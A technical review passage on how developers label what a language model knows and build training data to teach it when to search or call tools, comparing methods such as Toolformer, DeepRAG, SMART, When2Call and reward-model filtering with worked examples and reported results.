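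According to *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for knowledge boundaries, testing a model with a single prompt mixes up stored knowledge with the ability to follow instructions. The practical solution is to test the model with the prompt the product will use. If an assistant normally replies at once, a solve rate measured with long reasoning will overstate what it can answer.

Sampling settings also affect whether a question is labeled "known" or "unknown". Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each. Random sampling gives a solve rate of about 0.4, below AdaSearch's threshold, so the label will usually be "unknown". But a product that uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely answer, will get the question right every time. Lin and colleagues sampled randomly during training and used greedy decoding in their main tests, so they could have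 labeled a question "unknown" that the model would answer correctly in testing.

Training also changes what a model can answer from memory. In *SAAS*, the share of questions that a model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 of reinforcement learning to 24.3% at step 300. Chen and colleagues found a smaller shift. Between the first 40 steps and steps 201–240, the share of questions their model could answer both with and without search rose 4.2 percentage points, and the share it could answer neither way fell 5.8 points.

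These figures do not show whether the models learned new facts or became better at recalling and presenting facts they already had. Either way, labels made before training can go out of date. A question labelled as needing search at step 100 may no longer need it at step 300, but the old label would still teach the model to search.

Two experiments suggest that outdated labels reduce accuracy. *SAAS* compared labels fixed before training with labels updated throughout it. Accuracy was 42.8% with the fixed labels and 45.8% with the updated ones, both with about one search per question. Chen and colleagues took fixed labels from a model that had already finished training, so the labels overstated what the model could answer early in training. Accuracy on multi-step questions was 45.8% with these labels and 46.8% with updated ones.

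A model's knowledge may need to be labelled only once, if this is done after the training that changes what it knows. Lin and colleagues first trained a model to answer questions, then labelled what it knew, and only then trained it to decide when to search. Its search-decision F1 was 54.0, compared with 51.3 for a version that learned both skills together and updated its labels at every step. The two versions differed in more than their labels, so the labelling may not explain the whole gap.

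The same issue arises when developers replace the model. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the boundary also differs between image generators, and that a search policy that helps a weak generator can harm a stronger one. Developers therefore need to check labels made for one version of an assistant before reusing them for the next.

### When a wrong answer does not call for a search

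Many methods treat a low solve rate as an instruction to search. AdaSearch, for example, labels any question whose solve rate is below its threshold "search needed". The label depends only on *p*, not on *s*, so it is reliable only if searching helps whenever the model doesn't know the answer.

*LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) shows how badly this assumption can fail. It tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets, both without retrieval and with one retrieval per question. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, the model got 10.6% right from memory, so the label would mark the other 89.4% as needing a search. Yet retrieving for every question lowered accuracy to 10.0%. On HotpotQA, another multi-step set, retrieval raised accuracy from 28.6% to 41.0%. A better search process might also have helped on MuSiQue, but one cannot tell that from a closed-book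 score.

The assumption also affects how researchers score search decisions. Lin and colleagues tested their model on questions that nobody can answer and counted every search as correct, because the model could not answer from memory. AdaSearch scored 100% on this test. By the rule *s* − *p* > *c*, all of those searches were wasted, because searching could not answer the questions either.

*SAAS* avoids part of this problem by measuring the model both with and without search. For each training question, the model makes four attempts without search and four with it. The labels follow from the number of right answers:

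- "No search" applies if at least two of the four attempts without search are right.
- "Search needed" applies if none of the attempts without search is right but at least one with search is.
- "Undetermined" covers everything else, including questions that the model never gets right.

The next table applies these rules to the three earlier example questions, using the same invented probabilities, to give the chance of each label.

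| Question | *p* | *s* | No search | Search needed | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 0.95 | 0.90 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Recent event | 0.30 | 0.80 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Question no page answers | 0.10 | 0.12 | 5% | 26% | 69% |

The paired comparison helps most with the question that no page answers. If we labeled a question "search needed" whenever the model gave fewer than two right answers from memory, this one would get that label 95% of the time, compared with 26% under the paired comparison.

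The recent event is often mislabeled. Searching raises the chance of a right answer from 0.30 to 0.80, but the question gets the label "no search" 35% of the time, more often than "search needed". This happens because two correct answers from memory are enough to produce that label, however well the attempts with search turn out. Subtracting the two solve rates would estimate *s* − *p* directly. But with four attempts on each side, the standard error for this question would be about 0.30, so a gain of 0.50 would often look much smaller or larger than it is.

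*SAAS* also tried requiring one, three or four right answers from memory instead of two. Accuracy was 45.8% with two and 43.0–43.7% with the others. *SAAS* reports one result per setting, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

Chen and colleagues make a similar comparison, with eight attempts without search and sixteen with it. They sort questions into four groups: those the model answers correctly both ways, only with search, only without search, or neither way. They estimate that 70–80% of questions have at least one right answer among the 24 attempts. A closed-book test would mark the remaining 20–30% as needing a search, even though all sixteen attempts with search failed.

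A closed-book test would not identify which questions a model answers correctly only without search. In one example, the model searched for when Arline Burks Gant died. The search returned passages about Barbara Stoddard Burks, and the model treated the two as the same person and answered wrongly. It answered correctly without search.

However, the unequal numbers of attempts favor searching. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, with or without search. At least one of the sixteen attempts with search will succeed 56% of the time, compared with 34% for the eight without. Search would then seem necessary 37% of the time and harmful only 15% of the time. Equal numbers of attempts would remove this bias.

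Tan and colleagues object to labels based on such comparisons, because the labels depend on how good the search engine is and how complete its documents are. In their tests, retrieval improved only about 66% of answers to a set of long-form questions. They preferred to label questions by how well the small model answered from memory.

Their objection is sound if the aim is to measure knowledge alone. But a search decision also depends on what the search engine can find, so the label's dependence on the engine is useful for making that decision, provided the engine used for labelling resembles the one in the product. *SAAS* searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which could not contain a metal price from November 2025, so the comparison could not have shown that looking up the price helps. With live web search, the same question would probably have a high *s*, and the label could change even if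 the model's knowledge did not.

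## How are training examples of searching and not searching chosen?

After estimating what a model knows, developers decide which requests to pair with a search in training, which to pair with a direct answer and which to leave out. Some decide by comparing the model's own results with and without search. Others rely on a stronger model's judgment or on the dataset a question comes from.

### Keeping the calls that help

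*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a 6.7-billion-parameter model build its own training examples from ordinary web text. The model picks places where a tool might help and writes a call for each, and a program runs the calls. A filter then keeps a call only if its result makes the following text easier for the model to predict.

The filter measures this with a weighted loss over the next five tokens:

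*L* = −Σ *w*ₜ ln *P*(*x*ₜ)

Here *P*(*x*ₜ) is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The weights *w*ₜ are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so a call has to come just before the words it helps with. Let *L*₊ be the loss when the model sees the call and its result. Let *L*₋ be the lower of two other losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The filter keeps the call if

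*L*₋ − *L*₊ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developer sets.

Suppose a call is placed just before the number in "The Nile has an approximate length of 6,853 kilometers". Without the call, the model gives the next five tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, for a loss of 1.23. With the call and its result in the context, it gives each token 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The gain of 1.12 passes a threshold of 1, so the filter keeps the call. If the model had partly known the length and given the first token 0.6 and the rest 0.9 without the call, the gain would be only 0.14 and the filter would discard the call. The filter would also discard it if the query alone had reduced the loss to 0.70 by indicating that a length was coming.

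This gain corresponds to *s* − *p* in the rule for when to search, and τ corresponds to *c*. But Schick and colleagues chose τ for each tool to get enough examples, not to match *c*. Raising τ from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of Wikipedia search examples from 207,241 to 13,944.

The filter rewards predictable text, so it can give a high score to a search that returns nothing useful. For the text "Catch this fast train to success!", the search returned a passage about a 1971 pop single called "Fast Train", and the call scored 0.92.

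Schick and colleagues dropped every text in which no call survived. The remaining texts still teach the model not to call, because at every position without a call it learns to continue the sentence. As a result, the trained model was somewhat selective. On T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact, it called a tool for 40.3% of them. It completed 44.3% of the others correctly, compared with 34.9% of all the statements when its tools were off, so it tended to skip the tool where its memory was better.

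On WebQuestions, a set of ordinary factual questions, Toolformer made calls for only 8.5% of questions. Schick and colleagues therefore let it start a call whenever the call token was among its ten most likely next tokens. Calls rose to 98.1% on T-REx and 100% on WebQuestions. Accuracy on WebQuestions rose from 19.3% to 26.3%, but the model was no longer selective about when to make a call.

### Trying both choices at every step

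*DeepRAG* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds training examples from questions that need several facts. The model breaks each question into smaller ones, and it can answer each of these from memory or with retrieved documents, so two smaller questions give four paths. A program tries the paths with the fewest retrievals first and stops at the first one that leads to the right final answer. If the model fails with no retrieval but succeeds when it retrieves only for the second question, the training example shows an answer from memory followed by a retrieval. If no path works, the question yields no example.

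Training on the paths with the fewest retrievals improved the answers as well as saving searches. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 44.6 across the test sets when trained on these paths, 41.1 when trained on those with the most retrievals and 40.6 when trained on paths picked at random. Time-sensitive questions were an exception, perhaps because they nearly always need a search. On these, the model scored 50.5 with the fewest retrievals, 51.1 with the most and 51.4 with random paths.

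Guan and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of choices, marking the choice on the best path as better than its alternative. On one test set, this raised the correlation between the model's retrieval decisions and its need for retrieval from 0.39 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Lucky guesses are a weakness of this design. Three smaller questions give eight paths, and if each path had an independent 5% chance of reaching the right answer by luck, at least one would do so 34% of the time. Because the program tries the paths with the fewest searches first, a lucky guess from memory can easily become a training example of not searching. *DecEx-RAG* (2025) builds a similar tree but scores each intermediate step over several rollouts, which should reduce the influence of any single lucky path.

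### Labels from another model

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to split each question into steps, label each step as needing a tool or not, and write a reason for each label. For instance, a question about the newest chip from Tim Cook's company combines a stable fact (the company is Apple) with one that needs a search. Qian and colleagues discarded questions whose steps all needed a tool or all didn't, so each remaining question shows both behaviors.

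Qian and colleagues trained five models on this data. On questions about changing facts, tool calls fell from between 1.2 and 2.1 per question to almost exactly one, and accuracy rose by 3 to 15 percentage points. They call this near-optimal. But every question of this type that they kept for training needed at least one tool call, and they built the test questions in the same way, so a model that had learned only to search once per question would look equally good.

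The results in mathematics were mixed. On grade-school problems from GSM8K, which were not in the training data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used tools unnecessarily on 66% of all problems before training and 38% after. On harder problems like those it had trained on, the rate barely changed, going from 35.6% to 35.2%. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on these harder problems fell from 76% to just under 70%.

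Qian and colleagues used the same labels for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The labels therefore describe a kind of question, such as one about a slowly changing fact, rather than what a particular model knows.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) covers a different reason not to call a tool, namely that the call would fail. Ross and colleagues had a language model take a question that a given tool can handle and write two variants of it. One variant lacks a detail that the tool requires, so the right response is to ask for it. The other is on a related subject that the tool can't handle, so the right response is to say so. They removed questions that a knowledgeable model could answer without a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong. In terms of the search rule, their examples teach a model to recognize a low *s* but not a high *p*.

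They tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

| Model size | Training | Correct calls when a tool fits | No call when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Existing tool data only | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4 billion | New examples added to SFT | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4 billion | New examples as preference pairs | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8 billion | Existing tool data only | 62.2% | 36.3% |
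| 8 billion | New examples added to SFT | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8 billion | New examples as preference pairs | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Adding the new examples to SFT made both models better at avoiding unnecessary tool calls but worse at calling a tool when they should. Training on preference pairs, each with a right and a wrong response, prevented this decline in the larger model and reduced it in the smaller one. This may be partly because half of the pairs matched a correct tool call with a faulty one. Ross and colleagues also tried an easier way to make "do not call" examples, pairing tools at random with unrelated requests, but this too made the model less likely to use tools.

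### Two datasets as two labels

*SEM* (Sha, Cui and Wang, 2025) takes half of its training questions from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, to represent what the model does not know. The other half come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and represent what it does know.

Sha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes a first answer before it chooses whether to search. If that answer is right, the model earns a reward only by stopping there. If the answer is wrong, the model can earn a reward only by searching and then answering correctly.

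| Test set | 7B model: correct | 7B model: searched | 14B model: correct | 14B model: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 15.6% | 97.4% | 20.6% | 97.1% |
| HotpotQA | 35.8% | 97.5% | 40.4% | 98.8% |
| MMLU | 70.9% | 1.8% | 75.6% | 0.1% |
| GSM8K | 71.8% | 14.6% | 79.4% | 0.8% |

The search rates follow the dataset more closely than they follow the model's knowledge. They would be close to ideal if every MuSiQue question needed a search and no MMLU question did, but the 7B model got 29.1% of the MMLU questions wrong and searched on only 1.8%, so it answered at least 27% of them wrongly without searching. It also searched on 97.5% of HotpotQA questions, although Guan and colleagues found that a Qwen model of the same size could answer 18.9% of them from memory.

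A model could produce this pattern by learning the format of the questions. MMLU questions come with answer options and MuSiQue questions do not, so the options alone show which half of the training data a question belongs to. The reward does little to prevent this. If the model gets 70% of MMLU questions right but cannot tell which ones it will get wrong, never searching on them earns an average reward of 0.70, while always searching earns at most 0.30 because a search is rewarded only when the first answer was wrong.

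The GSM8K results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the 14B model almost never searched on these problems even though they have no answer options and were not in the training data. The model may still have learned a rule about subject matter, since arithmetic problems look nothing like questions about people and places. A better test would remove the options from MMLU questions and add them to MuSiQue questions. If the search rates changed with the options, the model would have learned the format.

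Tests of finished assistants can have the same flaw. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's comparison of news and textbook questions, every model answered 98.5–99.5% of the textbook questions correctly without search. An assistant could therefore decide almost perfectly when to search on this test by recognizing news, without estimating what it knew.

### Matching the examples

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns a feature that merely accompanies the label in its training data, instead of the feature that ought to decide it. MiniMax kept conversation length uniform across its examples to prevent this. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples with a search and 1,000 without, and most of the searches come from short conversations:

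| | Short conversation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 900 | 100 |
| Direct answer | 100 | 900 |

A model that looked only at length would predict the right label 90% of the time. A model that also used the request's content would still make mistakes. Suppose the content alone gives an 80% chance of searching, or odds of 4 to 1. A short conversation multiplies these odds by 9, which raises the chance to 97%, while a long one divides them by 9, which lowers it to 31%. The model would then search when a question came at the start of a conversation, but usually answer the same question from memory near the end.

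Matching gives both labels the same mix of short and long conversations. The developer could keep 100 examples from each combination of label and length, but this would discard 1,600 of the 2,000. To keep them all, the developer can instead move 400 of the short search requests to the end of unrelated long conversations and make 400 of the direct answers in long conversations into standalone examples. Each combination then has 500 examples, and the chance of searching is 80% in both settings.

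Balancing one feature at a time can leave a combination of features that predicts the label. Suppose the search examples are short conversations about sports and long ones about films, and the direct answers are long conversations about sports and short ones about films. Length and subject are each balanced, but together they predict the label perfectly.

Developers need to balance only the features that have no bearing on whether a search would help. The word "today", for example, often means that a question needs a search, and a model would have trouble learning this from a dataset in which the word appeared equally often under both labels.

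Ross and colleagues' variants are closely matched. The three questions in each set share a subject and a tool, and differ mainly in the detail that decides the right response. But a language model rewrote two of the three, so a model could still use writing style as a shortcut to the label.

### What to do with mastered questions

MiniMax removed the questions its model had mastered from the search data. A developer can also keep those questions and pair them with direct answers. The two methods teach the model different things. If it has mastered 400 of 1,000 factual questions, the first method leaves 600 questions to train on, all in the search data, while the second also keeps the other 400 as examples of answering without a search.

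| Treatment of the 400 mastered questions | Examples with a search | Examples with a direct answer | Share with a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label them "search" like the rest | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Drop them | 600 | 0 | 100% |
| Keep them with direct answers | 600 | 400 | 60% |

Dropping the 400 mastered questions removes 400 examples of needless searching, but every factual question left in the set is then paired with a search. The model could learn to search for all factual questions, including those it has mastered, unless the training data elsewhere includes direct answers to similar questions. If the mastered questions stay in with direct answers, the model has to learn what distinguishes them from the 600 paired with searches. When the developer has matched the two groups well on other features, the main difference left is whether the model can answer from memory.

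Qian and colleagues drop questions that need no tool, though they keep known facts as steps within mixed questions. Ross and colleagues drop everything a model could answer alone. Sha and colleagues keep whole questions that they assume the model knows, and Guan and colleagues keep both whole questions and single steps that the model has answered from memory. None of these groups compares dropping such examples with keeping them on the same data. The closest evidence is Ross and colleagues' SFT result, in which extra examples of not calling a tool lowered the smaller model's score by 6.2 points on the calls it should have made. This suggests that the number of direct-answer examples also needs tuning.

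Questions with doubtful labels are safer to drop. If a model answers a question correctly about half the time, either label will often be wrong, and leaving the question out does little harm.

### Direct answers beyond the knowledge boundary

A training example that answers without searching does no good if the model doesn't know the answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned one of Google's PaLM 2 models on short factual questions and varied the share of questions whose answers the model did not know. They counted an answer as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts.

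The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy fell mostly after it had learned them. When half of the training facts were unknown, it answered 43.0% of the test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but 38.8% after it had memorized the whole training set. When all of them were unknown, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions about the facts it had originally known best. Removing the unknown examples avoided most of the decline.

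*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. When half of the training facts were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts left out of the training data fell about 15 points from its peak. Accuracy held steady when the model trained only on known facts. Self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier version, reduced the drop to about 2 points while the model still learned the new facts.

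Training on unknown facts might harm a model by teaching it to answer whether or not it knows, which would lead to under-search. Or the new facts might overwrite old ones, which would shrink the model's knowledge and leave its "known" labels out of date. Gekhman and colleagues favored the first explanation because the harm spread to kinds of facts that never appeared in training. Kaplan and colleagues found strong evidence of overwriting. New facts about invented places with realistic names damaged the model's memory of real ones, but even a million facts about random codes did almost no damage. A habit of guessing alone should have caused damage in both cases.

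Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested longer answers, which mix many claims. They split each training answer into claims, questioned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model about each one, and counted a claim as known if the model recalled it consistently. Then they trained versions of the model on answers with different shares of known claims. They trained every version on the same prompts, including 302 examples of declining to answer. The table shows how each version performed when asked for biographies of 500 people.

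| Known claims in training answers | Claims supported by evidence | Biographies declined | Total supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |

Training on answers with half of their claims unknown to the model did about as much harm as training on answers with all of them unknown, so removing only the worst answers may not be enough. All three versions of the model were trained on the same number of examples of declining, but only the version whose direct answers stayed within its knowledge often declined to write biographies. Search examples may likewise not teach a model when to search unless the direct answers it is trained on stay within its knowledge. This is a guess, because Becker and colleagues did not give their models a search tool.

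*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes earlier research that supports the guess. When a fine-tuned model gets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the responses that were paired with unfamiliar questions in training. A model trained on confident answers to such questions will tend to answer other unfamiliar questions confidently, so a model trained to search for them should tend to search.

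Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to respond "I don't know" to questions about unknown facts. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, up from 43.0% when it answered everything. But it answered only 36.3% of all the test questions correctly, so it also declined some that it would have gotten right. If the model has a search tool, a developer could replace "I don't know" with a search wherever a search would find the answer, and keep "I don't know" for questions like the one about the president in 2075.

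These findings suggest a risk in training on direct answers written by a stronger model. When GPT-4o marks a step as needing no tool and supplies the fact itself, a 7-billion-parameter model may learn to state something it doesn't know. Having the model write its own answers isn't enough to solve this, because some of them are false. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, 34.0% of the model's biographical claims were supported after training on its own unchecked answers, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT. Guan and colleagues' method partly guards against this by keeping a path only if the final answer is right. Other developers filter their data by what the model knows. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta aligned the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 with the model's existing knowledge, and *PRISM* (2026) describes a method called NOVA that filters examples by how familiar they are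 to the model.

Filtering the training facts too strictly can also lower accuracy. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on the facts it knew best scored 40.5%, while one trained on facts it recalled under some prompts but not others scored 43.6%. On test questions about these less certain facts, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. Practice at answering directly therefore helps most on questions where a search might also be worthwhile. Lin and colleagues' order of training suits this problem because the model practices answering before its knowledge is labeled, so it can learn from the uncertain facts before anyone decides which of them need a search.

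## What does reward-model filtering do to the training answers?

Pairing the right questions with a search does not ensure that the answers in the training examples are good. MiniMax used reward models to check them. The usual method for this is rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as one of the most widely used and least documented techniques in this stage of training. It has four steps:

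1. Sample several responses to each prompt.
2. Score every response with a reward model.
3. Keep the responses with the highest scores.
4. Fine-tune the model on those responses, as in ordinary SFT.

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. When a distribution is hard to sample from, a statistician can draw from an easier one and reject the draws that fail a test. Here the easy distribution is the model's ordinary output and the hard one is its good output.

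If 30% of a model's responses to a prompt are good, a sample of eight will contain at least one good response 94% of the time. This is useful for essays or code, but for a factual question, the good response may be a lucky guess from memory.

### MiniMax's four scores

MiniMax's reward models cover four dimensions.

| Dimension | How MiniMax scores a response |
|---|---|
| Correctness | For mathematics and reasoning, an early version of its model gives a pass or fail based on whether answers are consistent. For code, the score depends on how many test cases the program passes. |
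| Truthfulness | MiniMax samples responses, splits them into statements and groups the statements. Crowd workers verify them, and language models make automated comparisons to produce a score. |
| Helpfulness | Automatic rules check whether the response follows the user's constraints. People judge its coherence, depth, relevance and style. A weighted score combines the results. |
| Harmlessness | The early model scores safety, appropriateness and legal compliance, using prompts that MiniMax checked against human judgments. |

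For its general SFT data, MiniMax samples responses from specialist models at several levels of randomness, selects the best by these scores, and removes responses that are too similar to one another. For the search data, it reports only that it used each example's corresponding reward model. It does not give a cut-off or the number of examples it rejected.

None of the four dimensions includes *c*, the cost of a search, so a model that looks up the capital of France and answers correctly can get full marks. Under-search can still lower the scores when it causes an error, because a false answer from memory should lose marks for truthfulness.

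### Do weak examples damage other abilities?

MiniMax feared that weak search examples would damage the model's general abilities, and an experiment with coding agents suggests that such damage can be severe. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on attempts at 1,181 software tasks. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered attempts and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, training on unfiltered attempts cut its score from 0.608 to 0.090.

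The filter used GLM-4.6 itself to compare each attempt with the human developers' code. It also gave feedback for up to three revisions, so selection alone may not explain the difference. Training on the filtered data scored slightly higher than the original model, but the gain came from one scientific coding test and the average of the other four scores fell slightly, so filtering mainly kept the training from damaging the model.

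In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with function calls, which are commands a model writes for another program. They trained a reward model to tell right calls from wrong ones and used it to pick the best 8,000 of 16,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on those 8,000, on a random 8,000, and on all 16,000.

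| Training data | API-Bank, level 1 | API-Bank, level 2 | Average of four other tests | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.9 | 66.2 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| All 16,000 | 57.4 | 63.5 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| Random 8,000 | 49.9 | 54.1 | 61.7 | 58.4 |
| Best-scored 8,000 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 61.3 | 62.5 |

Models trained on the filtered set scored 4.1 points higher on average than models trained on a random set of equal size, but the whole gain came from API-Bank. The original model already did well on that test, and training on random examples made its score much worse. On the other four tests, where training helped most, filtering made no real difference.

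*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which trained models to grade other models' responses, compared filtered and random subsets of equal size. Filtering with reward models was highly effective on some datasets and less effective on others.

These three equal-size comparisons concern coding, function calls and grading. The closest evidence for search comes from *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which selected 10,000 of 80,000 records of a model researching hard questions. It scored each record on the share of queries that investigated a concrete candidate (weighted 0.8) and on how often the search changed direction (weighted 0.2).

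A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the 10,000 records kept did at least as well at search as one trained on all 80,000. On AIME25, a mathematics competition that needs no search, it scored 43.3% against 26.7%. This fits MiniMax's concern, but AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the gap is five problems. Zhou and colleagues did not report results for a random set of 10,000 either, so training on less search data may have preserved the model's mathematical ability, regardless of which records they kept.

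### How a quality filter can shift the search decision

Suppose a developer has 500 search examples and 500 direct answers, and a reward model accepts 80% of the search examples and 50% of the direct answers. That leaves 400 search examples and 250 direct answers, so search examples make up 62% of the training set instead of the 50% the developer intended.

The filter multiplies the odds of a search by the ratio of the acceptance rates, here 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A model that would otherwise search 30% of the time on a given request would search 41% of the time if it fully learned this shift. The effect compounds if the developer samples each new round of examples from the newly trained model and the acceptance rates stay the same. A share of searches that starts at 50% would then reach 72% after two rounds and 80% after three.

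This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and the shift could go the other way. With a poor search engine, for example, the search examples might fail more often than the direct answers.

Some of the shift may be desirable. If the filter rejects a direct answer because it is false, the model probably could not answer correctly from memory, and training on that answer would encourage guessing. But a rejection for brevity is not evidence that the model needed to search.

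Acceptance rates can also differ for reasons unrelated to quality. Agarwal and colleagues use a standard formula for the probability that response A is better than response B:

*P*(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *r* is the reward model's score, so a lead of 2 points means a probability of 0.88. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every response to that prompt would change none of the probabilities. A score of 3 on a weather question therefore need not mean the same as a score of 3 on a history question, yet a single cut-off for the whole dataset treats them as equal. Agarwal and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a penalty that keeps each pair's scores centered on zero.

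The balance of training examples does appear to affect tool use. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training examples that used a tool. The tools were a calculator, document retrieval for trivia questions, and a stronger model for difficult mathematics. As the share rose, models made more unnecessary tool calls but less often answered without a tool they needed. Each dataset had a share that minimized the two errors combined. The experiment supports only part of the argument, because a reward model did not cause the changes in balance, and the experiment may also have changed which questions appeared with a tool.

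*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) shows what can happen when training data has no examples of declining a request that matches a tool's topic but that the tool cannot fulfil. Its training data always showed a call for these requests. After training, the model got 272 test prompts wrong that the original model had got right. On 134 of these, it called a function when it should have declined.

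### Keeping the balance

A developer can filter each class separately, for instance by keeping the best half of the search examples and the best half of the direct answers. In the example above, this leaves 250 of each. To keep the same total of 650 examples with an even split, the developer would need 325 of each, including 75 direct answers that reward-model filtering had removed.

The alternative is to filter everything by one standard and rebalance afterwards. The developer can drop 150 of the 400 search examples, or keep them all and give each direct answer 1.6 times the weight in training. *ENVS* (2026) uses weights to solve a related problem in training agents to operate graphical interfaces. Easy tasks produce many successful examples and hard tasks few, so it gives each example from task *i* the weight

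*w*ᵢ = (1 − *SR*ᵢ)^β / *T*ᵢ,

up to a fixed maximum. *SR*ᵢ is the success rate on the task, *T*ᵢ is its number of successful steps, and β sets how strongly to favor hard tasks. With β = 1, a task with a 20% success rate gets eight times the total weight of one with a 90% success rate, if neither reaches the maximum.

Sampling more responses per prompt also narrows the gap. If every response has the same chance of passing as before, sampling four per prompt produces at least one passing response for 499 of the search prompts and 469 of the direct ones. Searches then make up 52% of the data. In practice, some direct prompts will fail every time because the model doesn't know the answer, and others will pass only because it guessed correctly.

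Restoring the number of examples lost to filtering is not enough if the replacements are the wrong kind. *Small agents should know what their tools do* added examples of the model declining because the tool was absent. The rate of correctly declining fell from 74.4% to 66.4% on one set of test prompts, because those prompts always included a plausible-looking tool. Adding near misses, in which the available tool was related but unsuitable, raised the rate from 75.0% to 89.6% on another set, about level with the original model. For search, examples of answering greetings directly would probably do little to teach a model which factual questions it can answer from memory.

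### Filters that count searches

Some filters select answers directly by how much the model searched. *EvolveSearch* (2025) keeps high-reward rollouts, then for each question chooses the one with the most tool calls. *SearchArt* (2026) keeps correct rollouts but discards any with fewer than three turns, which would remove a correct answer given immediately. These rules may suit a research agent that handles only hard questions, but they would encourage over-search in a general assistant.

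*HyperEyes* (2026), which trains agents to search with both text and images, instead keeps the shortest successful rollout for each question. It also discards rollouts with ungrounded reasoning, because a right answer may be a guess from memory. These filters and other checks reduced 271,000 questions to 30,000 examples.

*SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang et al., 2026) compared two filters for web research agents. One accepted any correct rollout, and the other chose the correct rollout that best combined few tool calls with few tokens. The model trained on the second filter's rollouts made 1–6% fewer rounds of tool calls across four benchmarks, and its accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.4 percentage points.

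The choice of questions may have mattered more. On GAIA, a set of multi-step research tasks, the original model averaged 11.6 rounds and got 33.9% of answers right. Training on any correct rollouts raised these figures to 25.9 rounds and 64.1%, while training on economical ones raised them to 24.5 rounds and 66.5%. Before applying either filter, Xie, Wang and colleagues had removed questions that a model solved in all four trial attempts. This excluded many of the easy questions that could have taught the model when to stop early.

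Their formula for tool use would also be risky for a general assistant. If the cheapest correct rollout uses *C*ₘ calls, a correct rollout with *C* calls scores

2e^−*d* / (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* = (*C* − *C*ₘ)/(*C*ₘ + ε)

and ε is a tiny constant. When the cheapest uses two calls, rollouts with two, four and six calls score 1, 0.54 and 0.24. But if one correct rollout uses no calls, *d* becomes enormous for every rollout that searched, and their scores fall to practically zero. One lucky guess would then beat every careful search.

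### Reward models for tool calls

A reward model could judge the decision to search or not if its training data included that decision. Current reward models for tools mostly judge whether a call uses the right function with the right values, not whether the model needed a tool. Agarwal and colleagues built a test of 1,500 requests, each with a right call and a wrong one. In 70% of the wrong calls, the error was an incorrect parameter value or function name. General reward models gave inconsistent results on this test, but large language models acting as judges all scored above 80%.

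*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test of 2,983 response pairs, including long conversations. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the better response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.2%, and training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.6% to 71.9%. A general reward model from the InternLM2 family scored 71.2% without special training for tools. But it rated each response separately, so order could not affect its result and guessing would have scored 50%.

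Li and colleagues label a response zero if it makes a different number of calls from the reference response, so a needless call gets a zero when the reference makes none. Developers could label search examples the same way, as long as the reference decisions reflect what their own model can answer from memory.

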